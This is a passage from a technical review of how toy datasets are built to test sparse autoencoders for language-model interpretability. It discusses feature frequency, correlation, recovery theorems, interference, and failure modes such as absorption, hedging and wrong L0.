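How often features fire differs greatly between toy datasets. In their second dataset, Korznikov and colleagues drew each feature's probability from a log-uniform distribution, so each tenfold range of probabilities contains the same share of the features. The probabilities run from about 3 in a million to about 6 in a hundred, and half the features fire on fewer than 1 vector in 2,000. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set the lowest base probability in SynthSAEBench at 1 in 2,000. Both papers describe their frequencies as having a long tail, but the rarest features in Korznikov and colleagues' dataset are more than a hundred times rarer than the rarest in SynthSAEBench.

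The rule for assigning strengths determines how easily active features can be told from absent ones. With Conjecture's range of 0 to 1, a tenth of the active features had a strength below 0.1 and were barely distinguishable from absent ones. In SynthSAEBench, features fire with an average strength of 4 to 5 and a standard deviation that is usually below 1, so almost every feature is clearly present or absent. This favours any autoencoder that uses a threshold to decide whether a feature is present. Neither dataset has some features that are typically ten times as strong as others, which is the case Ryan Greenblatt raised against the 2022 data.

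### What happens together

Independent firing is the simplest assumption and probably the least realistic, since a text about chess that mentions a bishop will often mention a rook. Correlated firing is easy to get wrong, as Conjecture's procedure showed. SynthSAEBench uses a cleaner method. For each vector, it draws correlated, normally distributed numbers, one per feature, and switches a feature on if its number exceeds a threshold. The threshold determines how often the feature fires, whatever the correlations are. For example, if two features each fire on 5% of vectors, they fire together on 0.25% of vectors when they are independent, and on about 1.2% when their underlying numbers have a correlation of 0.5.

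Random directions also make the overlap between two features independent of how often they fire together. Shi and colleagues describe small trained networks in which the two are linked. Features that rarely occur together can point in opposite directions with little interference, while correlated features may form clusters or rings. Interference in a trained network could therefore be lower than in a random arrangement of the same size, or it could be arranged so that it helps.

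Toy vectors are also independent of one another, whereas successive tokens come from the same text. A feature such as "in French" will stay on for hundreds of tokens. Korznikov and colleagues trained their autoencoders for Gemma on 500 million tokens in passages of up to 512, or about a million passages. For a feature that stays constant within a passage, this gives about a million independent observations, not 500 million. Shuffling the vectors before training doesn't increase that number. An ordinary sparse autoencoder processes each vector separately, so the independence assumption mainly affects how much data it needs and whether the test data are new. The assumption would matter more for a method that uses the order of the tokens.

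Most toy datasets contain no noise, so a dictionary with the right directions and strengths reconstructs the data exactly. Real activations may contain structure that no short list of features describes. An autoencoder trained on them has to leave that structure out or use latents to represent it, and a test on noiseless data can't show which it will do.

### Sign, and why MLP activations are different

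Feature strengths in toy data for sparse autoencoders are almost always zero or positive, to match latents that can't be negative. The Bernoulli-Gaussian model also allows negative strengths. This choice affects what counts as one feature. If a network represents past and future as opposite ends of one direction, they are one feature if strengths can be negative, or two features with opposite directions if they can't.

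MLP activations differ by construction from the 2022 toy data in the signs of their entries. A ReLU never gives a negative output, and the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU used in Conjecture's language model, never gives an output below about −0.17. The toy data used directions drawn from a sphere, which have roughly equal numbers of positive and negative entries, and added no offset, so about half the entries of an average toy vector were negative.

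A ReLU neuron's output is never negative, which restricts the possible feature directions. If there is no offset and a feature can be active alone, its direction cannot have negative entries. The dot product of any two such directions is therefore zero or positive, so no two can be opposite, and interference accumulates instead of partly cancelling out.

Conjecture proposed drawing the directions from a strictly positive distribution. The obvious method is to draw each entry from a normal distribution and drop the minus signs, but this gives any two directions a cosine similarity of about 2/π, or 0.64, which makes recovery a very different problem. The overlaps stay small only if each feature uses few neurons. If each direction uses a random 5% of the neurons, the average cosine falls to about 0.03. Researchers who want a realistic model of MLP activations therefore have to specify how many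 neurons a feature uses. Unlike MLP activations, the residual stream has no lower bound, so directions with both positive and negative entries are at least possible there.

### What the recovery theorems require

Mathematicians have studied when the features can be uniquely recovered from data of this form. In the easiest case, we know the dictionary of directions f₁ to f_N and a vector a, and want to find the strengths. There are more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many sets of strengths produce a, but we hope that only one of them is sparse.

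Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally Sparse Representation in General (Nonorthogonal) Dictionaries via ℓ¹ Minimization*, gave a condition in terms of μ, the largest overlap between any two directions, ignoring its sign. If there is no noise and the number of active features k satisfies

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

then no other description is as sparse, and minimising the sum of the absolute strengths finds the right one.

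The vector can't have another description with at most k features. If it had two, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. We can rescale this combination so that its largest coefficient is 1, then take its dot product with the direction that has this coefficient. That direction contributes 1, and the others, at most 2k − 1 of them, contribute at most μ each. They can cancel the 1 only if (2k − 1)μ is at least 1, which the condition on k rules out.

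Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane have μ = 1/2, so the condition allows only one active feature. This limit can't be raised if strengths can be negative, because the first two directions add up to the negative of the third. The first two features, each with strength 1, therefore look the same as the third feature with strength −1.

For SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report an overlap of about 0.15. That figure is the average of each feature's largest overlap, so μ is at least 0.15. The theorem's bound is then at most (1 + 6.67)/2, or 3.8, so it covers vectors with up to three active features, whereas the benchmark has 34 on average. Better directions wouldn't raise the bound enough to cover the benchmark. The Welch bound, a classical lower limit on μ that Shi and colleagues review, is √((N − D)/(D(N − 1))), or 0.035 for 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, so even with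 an ideal arrangement the theorem would cover at most 14 active features.

A learned dictionary is harder, because the directions are unknown too. In *Dictionary Identification*, Gribonval and Schnass (2010) asked when the true directions are a local minimum of the total absolute strength, among all the dictionaries that reproduce the training vectors exactly. They proved that this holds with high probability for Bernoulli-Gaussian strengths if the directions overlap little enough and the number of training vectors grows slightly faster than the number of dimensions. Training that starts close enough to the true directions will then stay there, but training from a random start may not reach them. The probabilistic result also covers only dictionaries with as many directions as dimensions, so it excludes superposition.

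Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Chen and colleagues that a modified sparse autoencoder recovers the features when the data come from a particular generative model. They add that anyone who applies such a theorem to a language model has to show that the theorem's assumptions hold there or that the result still holds when they don't.

Recovery can succeed even where the theorems don't guarantee it. Donoho and Elad's condition covers the worst combination of active features, so a single pair of similar directions can violate it, even if the two never fire together. By a standard estimate, the closest pair among 512 random directions in 256 dimensions has an overlap of about 0.28, which limits the guarantee to two active features. Conjecture had five active features and still recovered nearly all its directions. The closest pair among 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions has an overlap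 of about 0.5, which limits the guarantee to one active feature. Korznikov and colleagues had 20, and TopK still succeeded on their simpler dataset.

Other theorems cover more cases. Shi and colleagues explain that, for suitable random directions, sparse optimization can recover every combination of k features if D is at least some constant times k log(N/k). Ignoring the constant and using natural logarithms, D is 11 times k log(N/k) in the 2022 data, 3.7 times in SynthSAEBench, and about equal to it in the data of Korznikov and colleagues. That last dataset is therefore near or beyond the limit of what any guarantee of this kind could cover.

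Because of this gap, the overlap theorem gives no reason to trust a sparse autoencoder on data like these, or on a language model that resembles them. The theorem also concerns a different procedure, which solves an optimization problem for every vector. The evidence for the autoencoder on such data is therefore experimental and covers only the conditions tested.

### How large the interference is

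The following estimate, which none of these papers gives, makes it easier to compare their toy data. Suppose the feature directions are random and k other features are active, all with strength 1. The dot product of two random directions in D dimensions has mean 0 and variance 1/D. The interference on one feature is the sum of k such dot products, so its standard deviation is √(k/D). Among N features, the largest interference is roughly √(2 ln N) times the standard deviation. An active feature has a measured value of 1, plus or minus its interference.

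| | 2022 toy data | SynthSAEBench | 3,200-feature data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features, N | 512 | 16,384 | 3,200 |
| Dimensions, D | 256 | 768 | 100 |
| Active at once, k | 5 | 34 | 20 |
| Standard deviation of interference | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Largest interference | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Absent features that read above 0.5 | 0.1 | 140 | 420 |

The formula for the largest value gives results roughly 10–15% too high at these sizes, and the last row assumes that interference is normally distributed. Equal feature strengths are also a simplification. Conjecture's feature strengths varied between 0 and 1, which lowers the largest interference to about 0.3, but that would still hide a feature with a strength of 0.2. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pushed their directions apart, which removes the closest pairs. This can hardly change the standard deviation, because there are so many more features than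 dimensions that even the best arrangement has a total squared overlap only 5% below that of a random one.

The calculation supports Charlie Steiner's complaint that Conjecture had chosen an easy case. In the 2022 data, a threshold halfway between 0 and 1 would separate present features from absent ones almost perfectly when strengths are equal. In the 3,200-feature data, no threshold works. A threshold of 0.5 lets through about 420 absent features along with most of the 20 present ones, while a threshold of 1 loses half of those 20 and still lets through about 40 absent ones. Keeping the 20 highest readings, as TopK does, also fails, because only about seven of them would belong to present features.

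A separate encoder matrix doesn't help much in this setting, though its rows could in principle be better for reading the features than the feature directions themselves. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and their directions are spread evenly, the formulas that Shi and colleagues give for the best linear readout reduce to the original directions multiplied by D/N. With 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, every reading shrinks to 1/32 of its size. This reduces the squared error but doesn't make true and false readings any easier to tell apart.

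Yet TopK learned nearly all these directions. It could do so because interference varies from one vector to the next, while a feature's direction stays the same. In the 3,200-feature data, a single vector containing a given feature has a cosine similarity of only about 0.22 with that feature's direction, since some 20 features contribute equally. Averaging 2,000 such vectors and subtracting the average of all vectors preserves the feature's own contribution. The other features are on or off independently, so their contributions shrink to a total length of about √(20/2000), or 0.1. The cosine similarity with the true direction is then above 0.99. If each feature fires with probability 0.00625, a sample of 320,000 vectors supplies those 2,000 examples. For the rarest features in the long-tailed version, getting 2,000 examples would take more than 600 million vectors.

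The averaging requires knowing which vectors contain the feature, and an autoencoder has to infer this using the same poor readout. So the estimate shows only that the information is present in the data. Heavy interference may still disrupt training, and may partly explain why three of the four autoencoders failed. An autoencoder can also have the right directions and still identify the wrong features on a given input.

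### Each encoder has its own assumptions

A formula for the toy data covers only half of the comparison, because the autoencoder also has built-in assumptions about how features are arranged. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues this point and rewrites several types of sparse autoencoder as solutions to one optimization problem, with a different constraint on the latents for each type. The encoder first computes a list of raw scores, one for each latent, and then replaces it with the nearest list that satisfies the constraint. For a ReLU, no entry may be negative, so every negative score is set to zero. For TopK, at most k entries may differ from zero.

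The constraint determines the region of activation space in which a latent can fire. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires when a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a fixed value, so its region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. These encoders suit a feature if a flat boundary can separate the inputs that have it from those that don't.

A TopK latent fires when its score is among the k highest, so the region of activation space where it fires also depends on all the other latents. If the scores have no offsets, doubling the activation vector doubles every score and leaves their order unchanged, so TopK selects latents by the vector's direction alone. TopK also uses k latents for every input, which suits data where each input contains about the same number of features.

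Suppose two concepts lie along the same direction, one at a length of about 1 and the other at about 3. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 2 can detect the second, but no single JumpReLU latent can detect only the first, because that would require an upper limit as well as a lower one. TopK without offsets selects the same latents for both. Ordinary toy data give each feature its own direction, so they would never reveal this problem.

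Hindupur and colleagues studied two properties that concepts may have in practice: some need more dimensions than others, and some can't be separated by a flat boundary. In experiments ranging from toy data to real activations, they found that sparse autoencoders failed to recover concepts whose properties conflicted with the encoder's constraint. They also designed an autoencoder that allows for both. They concluded that no sparse autoencoder is universal, and that switching to a different type can reveal some concepts and hide others.

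The number of active features per vector may affect how autoencoders rank on toy data. The 3,200-feature data have about 20 active features in every vector, and the TopK autoencoder used exactly 20 latents. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to its hard limit on active latents, which leaves training less room to find other solutions. The close match between that limit and the data may also have helped. If so, TopK could lose some of its advantage on data where the number of active features varies widely between vectors, for example from 5 to 80.

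### An assumption sheet

A useful record of a toy dataset lists each assumption and the reason for it. The table below does this for the toy data in Conjecture's first report, using reasons from the report and from Sharkey's replies to its readers. "None stated" means that neither source gives a reason for the choice. Those choices are natural ones to change first when results on real activations differ from results on the toy data.

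| Assumption | The 2022 toy data | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Form of a feature | One fixed direction | None stated; the report lists it as a possible fault |
| Choice of directions | Random, uniform on a sphere | Spread out much like the arrangements that small trained networks learn |
| Combination | Plain sum | None stated |
| Dimensions | 256 | None stated; equal to the width of the language model's residual stream |
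| Number of features | 512 | More features than dimensions; the team expected a higher number in the language model |
| Active at once | About 5, varying between vectors | Only a few features are likely to be active at a time |
| Frequencies | Exponential decline | Some features are likely to be more common than others |
| Strengths | Uniform from 0 to 1 for every feature | No principled reason, according to Sharkey |
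| Firing together | Correlated probabilities, then independent draws | Related features are likely to fire together, though the procedure may not achieve this |
| Overlap and joint firing | Unrelated | None stated |
| Sign of strengths | Never negative | None stated; the report cites theory that requires it |
| Sign of directions' entries | Positive and negative | Avoids assumptions that hold only for MLPs |
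| Offset and noise | None | None stated; the report lists missing noise as a possible fault |
| Successive vectors | Independent | None stated |
| Autoencoder tested | ReLU encoder with an L1 penalty | Simple and easy to scale |

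## Changing one assumption at a time to find what breaks a method

To find out which assumptions a method needs, researchers can start from toy data on which it works, change one property of the data, train again and check whether it still works. They have to measure feature recovery separately from reconstruction, because some failures leave reconstruction perfect or even improve it.

When an autoencoder fails to recover the true features of toy data, researchers can also use the data to find out why. They can build a second autoencoder by hand from the true features and compare its loss with that of the trained one on the same data. If the hand-built autoencoder has the higher loss, the objective favours a wrong answer, and more data or longer training won't help. If it has the lower loss, the objective was fine and training failed to reach the right answer. Researchers can't make this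 comparison on a language model because they don't know its true features.

### Hierarchy

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested how an L1 autoencoder handles a feature that fires only when another does. Their toy data had four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, all with strength 1. Feature 0 fired on 25% of inputs, and features 1, 2 and 3 on 5% each. When the features fired independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them perfectly. They then made one change, so that feature 1 still fired on 5% of inputs but only when feature 0 was also present, as a feature for the word "short" would fire only when "starts with S" does. The autoencoder still recovered features 2 and 3, which stayed independent. But the latent for feature 0 no longer fired when feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 now pointed along the sum of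 the two directions. They call this absorption, because the latent for the specific feature has absorbed the direction of the general one.

An example shows why training leads there. Suppose a parent feature fires on 30% of inputs and its child fires on 10%, always together with the parent. The parent then fires alone on 20% of inputs.

| | Latents for the true features | Absorbing latents |
|---|---|---|
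| Parent alone (20% of inputs) | Parent latent fires | Parent latent fires |
| Parent and child (10%) | Both latents fire | Only the child latent fires, along parent + child |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Average L0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Both solutions rebuild every input exactly, but the absorbing one activates fewer latents, so any objective that rewards sparsity favours it. The L1 penalty also favours it, although that penalty measures total activity rather than the number of active latents. If every direction must have length 1, the absorbing child latent must fire with strength √2 to reproduce the sum of two perpendicular directions. Total activity then averages 0.2 + 0.1 × √2, or about 0.34, compared with 0.4 for the other solution.

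The usual scores would hardly reveal the problem. Explained variance is 1. The parent latent has exactly the right direction and never fires on inputs without the parent, but it misses a third of the inputs that contain it, so its F1 is 0.8. The child latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the child feature. A researcher who looks just at the inputs that activate the parent latent most strongly will see only correct examples.

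Chanin and colleagues then relaxed the conditions. When the parent's strength varied a little, one latent could not adjust parent and child separately, so the parent latent fired weakly again as a correction. With both features at strength 1, it fired at 0.22 instead of 1, and it switched off when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. Absorption also didn't require an exact hierarchy. When the parent was missing from 5% of the inputs containing the child, absorption was weaker but still occurred, with the parent latent firing at 0.67 on inputs that had both features.

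Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK autoencoder, which has no L1 penalty. That test used 12 features and limited the autoencoder to an average of two active latents per input. The firing probabilities imply that about 2.14 features were active on average, while representing them with absorption would take only about 1.9 latents. Absorption therefore helped keep the autoencoder within its limit, and the test doesn't show how much BatchTopK absorbs when the limit is well above the average number of active features.

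### Absorption in language models

To look for absorption in a language model, researchers need a concept whose presence they can check on every token. Chanin and colleagues chose a word's first letter. They trained a linear probe (a simple classifier on the activations) for each letter and compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind released for Gemma-2-2B. None of the autoencoders had latents that matched the probes.

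One case closely matches the toy pattern. In layer 3, a latent that seems to detect "starts with S" has an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on the token "short". Another latent, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires there instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly and so contributes a similar amount of the S direction. When the team removed this latent's contribution, the model became much less likely to name S as the first letter. When they repeated the test after removing the probe's direction from the latent, the effect almost disappeared. The model was therefore using the S component of the "short" latent, which cosine similarity alone couldn't have established.

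The team used this test to define an absorption rate. For each letter, they collected the tokens that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's main latents. They counted a token as absorbed if one other latent clearly had the largest effect on the model's answer and pointed at least slightly along the probe's direction. The rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classified correctly. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some that they had trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. It was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders. Training a sparser autoencoder puts more pressure on it to activate few latents, and a wider one has more specific latents that can absorb a general feature.

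The rate probably understates the problem, since it ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to another token. The test's need for a labelled concept is harder to overcome, because there is no probe to expose the missing cases of a feature that nobody has thought of. The toy results suggest that absorption might be detected without labels by checking whether the parent latent's encoder contains a negative component of the child that its decoder lacks, but Chanin and colleagues warn that other things could cause the same asymmetry.

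### Correlation with too few latents

Absorption requires a latent for each feature. If the autoencoder has room for only one of them, a different failure appears. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied the smallest example, an autoencoder with one latent, trained on toy data with two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂, both of strength 1. Ideally, the latent would represent only f₁, the more frequent feature. But when the features were correlated, the latent mixed them.

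The paper demonstrates this with training runs and plots of the loss. A short derivation gives nearly the same answer. Suppose that the latent fires with strength 1 exactly when f₁ is present. The autoencoder then has only two possible outputs: the offset c when f₁ is absent, and c + d when it is present, where d is the latent's direction. The squared error is smallest when each output equals the average of the inputs it stands for:

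c = P(f₂ | not f₁) f₂

c + d = f₁ + P(f₂ | f₁) f₂

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

d = f₁ + [P(f₂ | f₁) − P(f₂ | not f₁)] f₂

The bracket is zero only if f₂ is equally likely with and without f₁. Otherwise the best direction contains some of f₂, positive or negative according to the correlation. The four cases that Chanin and colleagues tried match this formula well:

| Relation between the features | P(f₂ given f₁) | P(f₂ without f₁) | Share of f₂ from the formula | What the trained latent contained |
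|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | f₁ only |
| f₂ fires only with f₁ | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | f₁ and about a quarter as much f₂ |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | some f₂, unless the L1 penalty was strong |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | a negative amount of f₂ |

In the independent case, f₂ went into the offset instead, with strength 0.2, as the formula for c predicts. In the hierarchical case, the trained latent contained somewhat more of f₂ than the formula predicts, because a real latent can fire more strongly when both features are present. Accounting for this raises the prediction to 0.24.

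The name hedging fits because a latent can have a lower average squared error if it is slightly wrong on many inputs than if it is badly wrong on a few. In the earlier example, the parent is on for 30% of inputs and the child for 10%. If the only latent points along the parent, it misses the child on 10% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.1. Adding a third of the child's direction to the latent creates an error of 1/9 where the parent is alone, but reduces the error from 1 to 4/9 where both are present, so the average falls to 0.067.

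A stronger sparsity penalty prevents hedging only when the correlation is positive and fairly weak. In that case, mixing in f₂ makes the latent fire on more inputs, which increases the penalty. In a hierarchy, the child never appears alone, so mixing it in causes no extra firing. A negative component of f₂ causes none either. Adding a second latent solved the problem for features that were merely correlated, but with a strict hierarchy it would replace hedging with absorption.

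The first block of latents in a Matryoshka autoencoder must reconstruct the activations on its own. This discourages absorption, because a parent latent that stayed off when a child feature was present would increase the block's error. But a small block is also a narrow autoencoder, so it hedges. Chanin and colleagues noticed that the two failures push the parent's encoder in opposite directions, since hedging adds some of the child feature and absorption subtracts it. On toy data with one parent and three children, they weighted the first block's loss by 0.25, and the errors roughly cancelled. The cancellation depends on the features' frequencies, and they don't expect one weight to suit every family of features.

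Chanin and colleagues argue that autoencoders for language models are almost certainly too narrow, because even very wide ones appear to miss features. To measure hedging without the true features, they trained an autoencoder on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, added 64 latents and continued training. They also continued training a copy on the same tokens without adding latents. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent should shift along the new one's direction. The hedging degree is the average size of this shift, minus the shift along 64 random directions.

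It was much higher in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer, and it remained above zero even with 65,536. In a separate run that added a single latent, the new latent responded to stylesheet links in web pages. The old latent that changed most along its direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use for stylesheet links and other purposes. This is the kind of parent-child pair one would expect from the toy model. However, the random baseline may be too lenient. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and both the new latents and ordinary training noise probably favour those directions. Some of the measured shift could therefore be unrelated to hedging, though noise wouldn't obviously explain why the shift is so much larger in narrow autoencoders.

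### The wrong number of active latents

An autoencoder with a latent for every feature can still mix features together if it can't use enough latents at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested this with five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so that two were active on average. Feature 0 was positively correlated with each of the others, which were otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK autoencoder with L0 set to 2 learned all five features perfectly. They then lowered L0 to 1.8 and trained from that perfect solution, and the latents for features 1 to 4 each acquired some of feature 0 but none of each other's features. When the correlations were negative, the latents acquired a negative amount of feature 0 instead.

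The cause is similar to that of hedging. With a limit of 1.8, some inputs contain features that get no latent. The latents that do fire can reduce the resulting error by including part of the features that tend to be missing when they are active. In a language model, negative correlations are very common because most topics exclude most others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component for Harry Potter.

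They repeated the experiment with 50 features in 100 dimensions, random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An autoencoder with L0 set to 11 learned the features exactly. With L0 set to 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct, while setting it to 5 affected every latent. The researchers also built the correct autoencoder by hand and limited it to five active latents. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained autoencoder with mixed latents, so the problem was the objective rather than the training. They also prove that when L0 is below the true value, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error.

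This undermines a common way to compare autoencoders, plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the one with the lower curve. On these toy data, researchers using this plot would reject the correct dictionary at every L0 below 11. Starting training with too low an L0 also causes errors that persist after L0 is corrected. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, the autoencoder ended with the correct features, but when they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents remained wrong.

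Mixed latents share components, so their directions overlap more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested whether this overlap could indicate a wrong L0 by measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of latents. The average was lowest at the true L0 on the toy data, and it also had a clear minimum on Llama-3.2-1B. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, it changed little over a wide range of L0 but rose sharply at low L0. In both models, sparse probing worked best at an L0 of about 200, and the sharp rise in similarity began just below that. Many publicly available autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so the researchers conclude that most are too sparse.

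The evidence that L0 can be too low is stronger than the evidence for any particular value. The first-letter experiments in *A is for Absorption* also used Gemma-2-2B, but the best single latents in the first half of the model came from autoencoders with an L0 of about 25 to 50. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because they used different types of autoencoder and the later probes could combine 16 latents. But the best L0 also differed by letter, and the lowest values worked best for rare letters such as z. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso similarly found that, at an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to fire too often and others not often enough. A language model may have no single correct L0 for all latents, even if a simple toy dataset does. JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent, did better than BatchTopK at high L0 on the language model. On the toy data, its L0 settled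 near the true value for a wide range of penalties.

### Features that always come in combinations

Correlation can also cast doubt on what the true features are. Chanin and colleagues mention an argument by Demian Till that autoencoders may invent features to increase sparsity, such as a "red triangle" feature in addition to "red" and "triangle". A small toy experiment tested a pure version of this, in which each input combined one of two x features with one of two y features, like a colour and a shape. A network like those Elhage and colleagues studied compressed the inputs to two dimensions. It placed x₁ opposite x₂ and y₁ opposite y₂, with the two pairs at right angles. Autoencoders trained on the compressed vectors mostly learned the diagonals, which represent combinations such as x₁ with y₁.

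When the two active features always had equal strength, learning their combinations instead of the original features was hardly a mistake. Every vector lay on a diagonal, so the four combinations described the data better than the four original features. More surprisingly, the autoencoders learned the diagonals even more cleanly when the strengths varied independently between 0 and 1, so the vectors filled a whole square.

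The L1 penalty explains this. Let the two strengths be u and v, with u the larger. Latents along the original features have a total activity of u + v. Latents of length 1 along the diagonals can rebuild the same point with activities (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2, which add up to √2 × u. Averaged over the square, the totals are 1 for the original features and 0.94 for the diagonals. Both dictionaries rebuild every vector exactly with two active latents, so their losses differ only in the penalty, which is slightly lower for the combinations. Some training runs found the original features, but others with the same settings found combinations at a lower loss.

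Including vectors that contain only one feature changes the calculation, because a latent along that feature has activity u, while the diagonals again need √2 × u. If feature strengths are independent, the penalty favours the original features when more than about 22% of the vectors contain only one feature. If the strengths are always equal, the threshold is about 59%. In natural text, colours often appear without shapes, so the toy result probably overstates the danger for such pairs. The result is more relevant to properties that always occur together with some other property of a certain kind.

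One could also object that this isn't a failure. The autoencoder receives only the compressed vectors, and nothing in a uniformly filled square indicates whether the researcher generated it from the sides or the diagonals. A researcher who calls the sides "true" is using knowledge that the data don't contain. A controlled test is informative only if some method could in principle find the intended answer from the data.

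### Frequency and crowding

The experiments on absorption, hedging and wrong L0 mostly used perpendicular features, which removes interference and makes the cause of each failure clear. Korznikov and colleagues kept the features' firing independent but crowded 3,200 features into 100 dimensions. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered nearly all of them and the other three types of autoencoder recovered almost none. With a long tail of rare features, TopK's recovery fell to 43% and the others' rose to 7–9%. All the autoencoders had the correct number of latents and the correct L0, so neither hedging from too few latents nor a wrong L0 explains the failures.

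The version of the paper presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, also reports 7–9% for those three types. The comparison is well controlled because only the frequencies differ between the two settings. The long tail probably helped the three weaker types because it also makes some features very common. The most common features fire about ten times as often as those in the equal-frequency data, so the autoencoder gets about ten times as many examples of them.

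Most of the features recovered from the long-tailed data were common ones, though Korznikov and colleagues report that Matryoshka found a few more of middling frequency and missed some of the most common. If recovery had followed frequency exactly, then by the formula for the data, TopK's 43% would reach down to features that fire on about 1 vector in 1,100 and would account for about 99% of all feature firings. The 57% that TopK missed would account for the remaining 1%, so learning them perfectly would hardly change the explained variance. The 8% that the other three types recovered would be the features that fire on more than about 3% of vectors, and would account for a little over half of all firings.

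A recovery of 43% may therefore be good enough to summarize what a model usually represents. But a researcher looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour needs the rare features, and missing one of them has almost no effect on reconstruction.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the missing tail of rare features to the reconstruction objective, which gives more weight to frequent features. This is plausible, but there were enough latents for every feature, and a latent for a rare feature would still have reduced the error a little. Too little training on the rare features could produce the same result. Fixing the decoder at the true directions and training only the encoder would help to separate the two explanations. If the error then fell below that of the ordinary autoencoder, the true dictionary would be better by the objective's own measure, and the problem would be that training failed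 to find it. The same test would be useful for the three failures on equal frequencies, which are harder to explain because no feature was rare.

The experiment provides less evidence about crowding, because Korznikov and colleagues didn't vary the number of features per dimension while holding the rest constant. No experiment can do this perfectly, since the average number of active features equals the number of features times their average frequency. Adding features therefore either makes each one rarer or makes more of them active at once, and both affect recovery. The best available test would add features both ways and compare the results.

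They also argue that failure on independent features is already conclusive, because realistic correlations could only make recovery harder. The absorption and hedging results support this. But the long tail also made the data more realistic, and three of the four types recovered more features with it than without it.

### Curved features

All these tests assume that a feature is a single direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite work by Engels and colleagues, which found that language models represent some concepts as circles. In a toy dataset, a researcher could replace one of these directions with a circle, so that the active feature can point at any angle in a plane. A score such as MMCS would then have no single direction to compare with the latents.

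Some geometry shows what an autoencoder would gain by covering the circle with many latents. Suppose it can use only one latent on the circle for each input, and spaces n of them evenly. The share of the circle's squared length that it fails to reconstruct is then:

| Latents on the circle | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share missed | 18% | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

Each doubling of the number of latents reduces the error by about a factor of four, and there is no correct number. If the autoencoder can use two latents at once, four latents, two for each axis, can reconstruct the circle exactly. But their total activation averages 1.27 for a circle of radius 1, and many closely spaced latents lower this average towards 1, so an L1 penalty also favours using more latents.

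These latents are not available for other features. Suppose that the circle is active on 1% of inputs and that there are many straight features of the same strength, each active on 1 input in 100,000. With one active latent per input, adding a latent to the circle reduces the error more than adding one for a rare feature until the circle has about 19 latents. For the surface of a sphere, the number is about 45, and it rises steeply with the number of dimensions. A few curved features of low dimension would therefore waste little of a large dictionary, but common features that fill a surface of many dimensions could take up much of it and leave rare features without latents.

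On real activations, this would look like a group of latents with similar directions that respond to neighbouring values, such as successive days or months. The group would keep growing as the dictionary grows. A hierarchy of increasingly specific features would also keep splitting, so growth alone doesn't show that there is a curve. The latents' directions might show this if they form a closed ring rather than a cluster around a parent.

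The table lists the failures together with the traces that a researcher could look for in a language model.

| Property of the data or autoencoder | What goes wrong | Effect on reconstruction in toy data | Sign on real activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child feature fires only with its parent | The parent latent is silent when the child latent fires | None | A probe detects the concept where its latent is silent, and a more specific latent supplies the direction |
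| Correlated features, too few latents | A latent mixes features | Better than with the true direction | Old latents shift along the directions of newly added ones |
| Correlated features, L0 too low | Nearly all latents mix features | Better than with the true dictionary | Overlap between latents rises sharply as L0 falls |
| L0 too high | Some latents mix features | Little to lose, since the true dictionary already fits | Overlap rises again, often only slightly |
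| Features that always come in combinations | Latents stand for combinations | None | No known sign without labels for the separate features |
| Long tail of rare features | Rare features have no latent | Very small | Labelled rare concepts have no matching latent |
| Curved features | Many latents share one feature | Improves with each added latent | Latents with similar directions respond to neighbouring values |

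## Checking the assumptions against real activations

The toy experiments show which properties of data make a sparse autoencoder fail, but not whether a language model's activations have those properties. To check, researchers can start with statistics they can compute without knowing the features. They can then compare artificial activations with real ones, run the method on controls that lack the structure it is meant to find, and see whether a second training run gives the same result.

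### Statistics of single vectors

The signs of MLP activations are easy to check, and they have changed since 2022. A ReLU neuron never gives a negative output and a GELU neuron gives only slightly negative ones, which restricts the possible feature directions. Most current models use gated feedforward layers instead. For an input x, the neurons' outputs are

(Ux) ⊙ σ(Gx)

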